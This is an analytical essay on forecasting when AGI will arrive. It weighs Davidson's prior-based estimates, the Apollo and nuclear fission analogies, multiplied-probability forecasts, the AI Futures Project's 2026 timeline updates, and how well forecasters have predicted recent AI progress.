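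Davidson leaves out how AI systems work and what they can do, so his figures are a starting point. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 21 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. AI progress since 2021 could well be evidence that strong, though much of it has been on tasks a computer can mark.

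### Goals with several parts

Davidson also considers what happens if AGI consists of several parts, all of them necessary. This assumption slightly raises the forecast if the chance of success in the first hundred years is held fixed. With two parts, the central calendar-year estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. Having more parts makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the fixed total probability falls in later decades. The model includes no information about how many parts researchers have already finished, so it allows for the possibility that only one is left.

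The result is very different if the forecaster claims to know how many parts remain. If each remaining part is still unsolved after 64 years of effort, applying Laplace's rule to each gives a 20% chance of finishing by 2036 with one part left, 4% with two, 0.8% with three, and under 0.2% with four. The original number of parts does not affect these figures.

The calculation multiplies the chances together, which is right only if the parts are independent. Apollo shows how badly this can mislead. In 1961 NASA had not chosen its route, made its main engine reliable, joined two spacecraft in orbit, tested the lunar soil or brought anyone back to Earth at 11 km/s. Someone who gave each of these a 20% chance and multiplied would have estimated the chance of a landing at about 1 in 3,000. NASA did them all in eight years, because the same money, engineers and physics helped with every one.

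Progress in different AI abilities is similarly linked, since one method has improved models at language, mathematics and programming together. Some abilities may not improve with the others. For example, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing new long-term memories.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, show how low a forecast can get when many probabilities are multiplied. They listed ten things that had to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%. They acknowledged that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had allowed for links between the steps and had not ignored other routes.

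"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, multiplies the probabilities of ten steps toward AI that does most human work, including physical work, at a low price. Only two of the steps are about missing ideas. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the algorithms and a 40% chance that someone would find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people do, which together make 24%. The other eight steps, which include cheap robots, enough chips and power, running costs below $25 an hour, and no war or regulation that stops the work, reduce the forecast by another factor of 60, to 0.4%. That figure gives little support to the view that AGI needs a breakthrough, because the two were not especially pessimistic about the ideas arriving within twenty years.

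### What Apollo leaves out

Davidson warns that his list of 11 advances is biased toward successes, and he tries to correct for this. The correction for Apollo, a single famous success, has to be large because politicians have announced other projects modeled on it.

In January 1971, President Richard Nixon told Congress that the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon should now go into conquering cancer. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. Nixon's advisers had the money and a clear goal, but they misjudged what kind of problem cancer was. Cancer is many diseases, and researchers didn't isolate the first human cancer gene until 1982.

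Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how much such cases matter. If the reference class is the Manhattan Project and Apollo, with two successes in two attempts, the next project has a 3/4 chance of success. Adding the cancer program and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative as failures lowers the chance to 1/2, and then adding the Human Genome Project as a success raises it to 4/7. With so few cases, the estimate depends largely on which projects are included.

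A technology that still lacks a key idea can arrive within years rather than decades. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Going from an unexpected discovery to a working weapon took about six and a half years, less than Apollo took with its physics already settled. Spaceflight took much longer, although a key idea was known early. Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in connection with space travel in 1903, 66 years before the Moon landing.

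The time from the key idea to the finished machine differed by a factor of ten between the two cases, and it depended mostly on how soon a government was willing to pay for the work. AI is closer to fission in this respect and may be even faster, because AI companies already have data centers that could run a new training method within weeks, whereas nobody had built a uranium separation plant in 1938. If one idea is missing, finding it may take nearly all the time that remains before AGI.

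If AGI depends on a breakthrough, forecasts of its arrival are prone to sudden changes. A careful forecaster in 1937 might have put the atomic bomb fifty years away and been right to cut that to ten in January 1939, when the discovery of nuclear fission was published.

### The range of published forecasts

Sarma and colleagues sort published views into three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect AGI by the early 2030s. The review's example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs more than scale, and they expect AGI anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Economic skeptics may accept an early date for AGI but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

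The forecasts of the first two groups overlap more than the groups' names suggest. LeCun, the review's main example of a paradigm shift advocate, disagrees sharply with Amodei about how to build AGI but less about when it will arrive. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. A decade from then is 2034, only a little after the maximalists' range ends.

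Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved much earlier. The median date on the forecasting website Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, cutting the expected wait from fifty years to seven. Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed AI researchers moved the date by which they saw even odds of machines outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Forecasts made with different methods have moved in the same direction, which Sarma and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasters were all watching the same models come out. Metaculus also uses an easier definition of AGI than most.

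#### The AI Futures Project

Among detailed forecasts, the AI Futures Project's has AGI arriving soonest. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. It has changed its estimates several times this year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the rapid takeoff the scenario described for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the 65% to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers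 than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved the date partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, which is another example of the missing-target problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the AI companies and extend that trend.

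After METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with their current forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather do without all its human researchers, even the best, than without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which would satisfy almost anyone's definition of AGI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and both are earlier than Hassabis's latest estimate of two to three years.

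The group used several methods, most of which gave dates in 2027. A straight-line projection of the recent rate of improvement in research ability gave the end of 2027 at the latest. Projecting the share of research tasks that Claude handles at Anthropic gave late 2027, while projecting the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

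These methods are less independent than their number suggests, because nearly all of them rely on what one company measured or allowed METR to see. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, but this depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half, which would reduce the speed-up to about 1.45 times or less. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. A model that gave such low odds to a result estimated only three months later may be wrong in several ways, and correcting them might not always make the forecast earlier. The group posted the forecast quickly and warned of possible errors, though it doubts that they would change the main conclusion.

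If two ideas are missing, then by the waiting-time formula researchers would have to find one about every eight months to meet the forecast. That rate would give them an even chance of finding both between 10 November 2026 and the end of 2027, with no time left to build anything. It is twelve times the rate of one idea per eight years. Cotra's guess that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast is close to that multiple, but she was describing people who mostly know what they are working on. If only one idea is missing, a rate of one every twenty months would be enough.

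### How well forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. This is evidence against a common objection to such short forecasts, that AI has always been overhyped. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

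| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
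| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The mathematics result matters most for the comparison with Apollo. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The breakthrough view relies on this gap, which turned out to be small in mathematics. Researchers who had spent their careers on AI were wrong about the date by 28 years.

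Forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasters could extend a trend by a year quite accurately, and they again underestimated progress when they missed.

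Todd's review probably exaggerates the problem somewhat because of when he wrote it. By October 2026, he could see that an event forecasters in 2025 had expected at the end of 2026 had come early, in July for example, but not that another would be delayed until 2028. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. But the review's timing can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath.

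Forecasters who reached a late AGI date by assuming that test scores would rise slowly have reason to move it earlier. The case is weaker for those whose date depends on when AI can learn on the job or exercise judgment about vague problems, because hardly any of the forecasts that have come due covered those abilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right.

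*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but it was still closer than almost everyone else's forecasts. Its authors' new forecast will be easy to check at the start of 2028 if companies say honestly whether they would dismiss their human researchers. If governments or companies slow development before then, as the authors want, nobody will find out whether the date was right.
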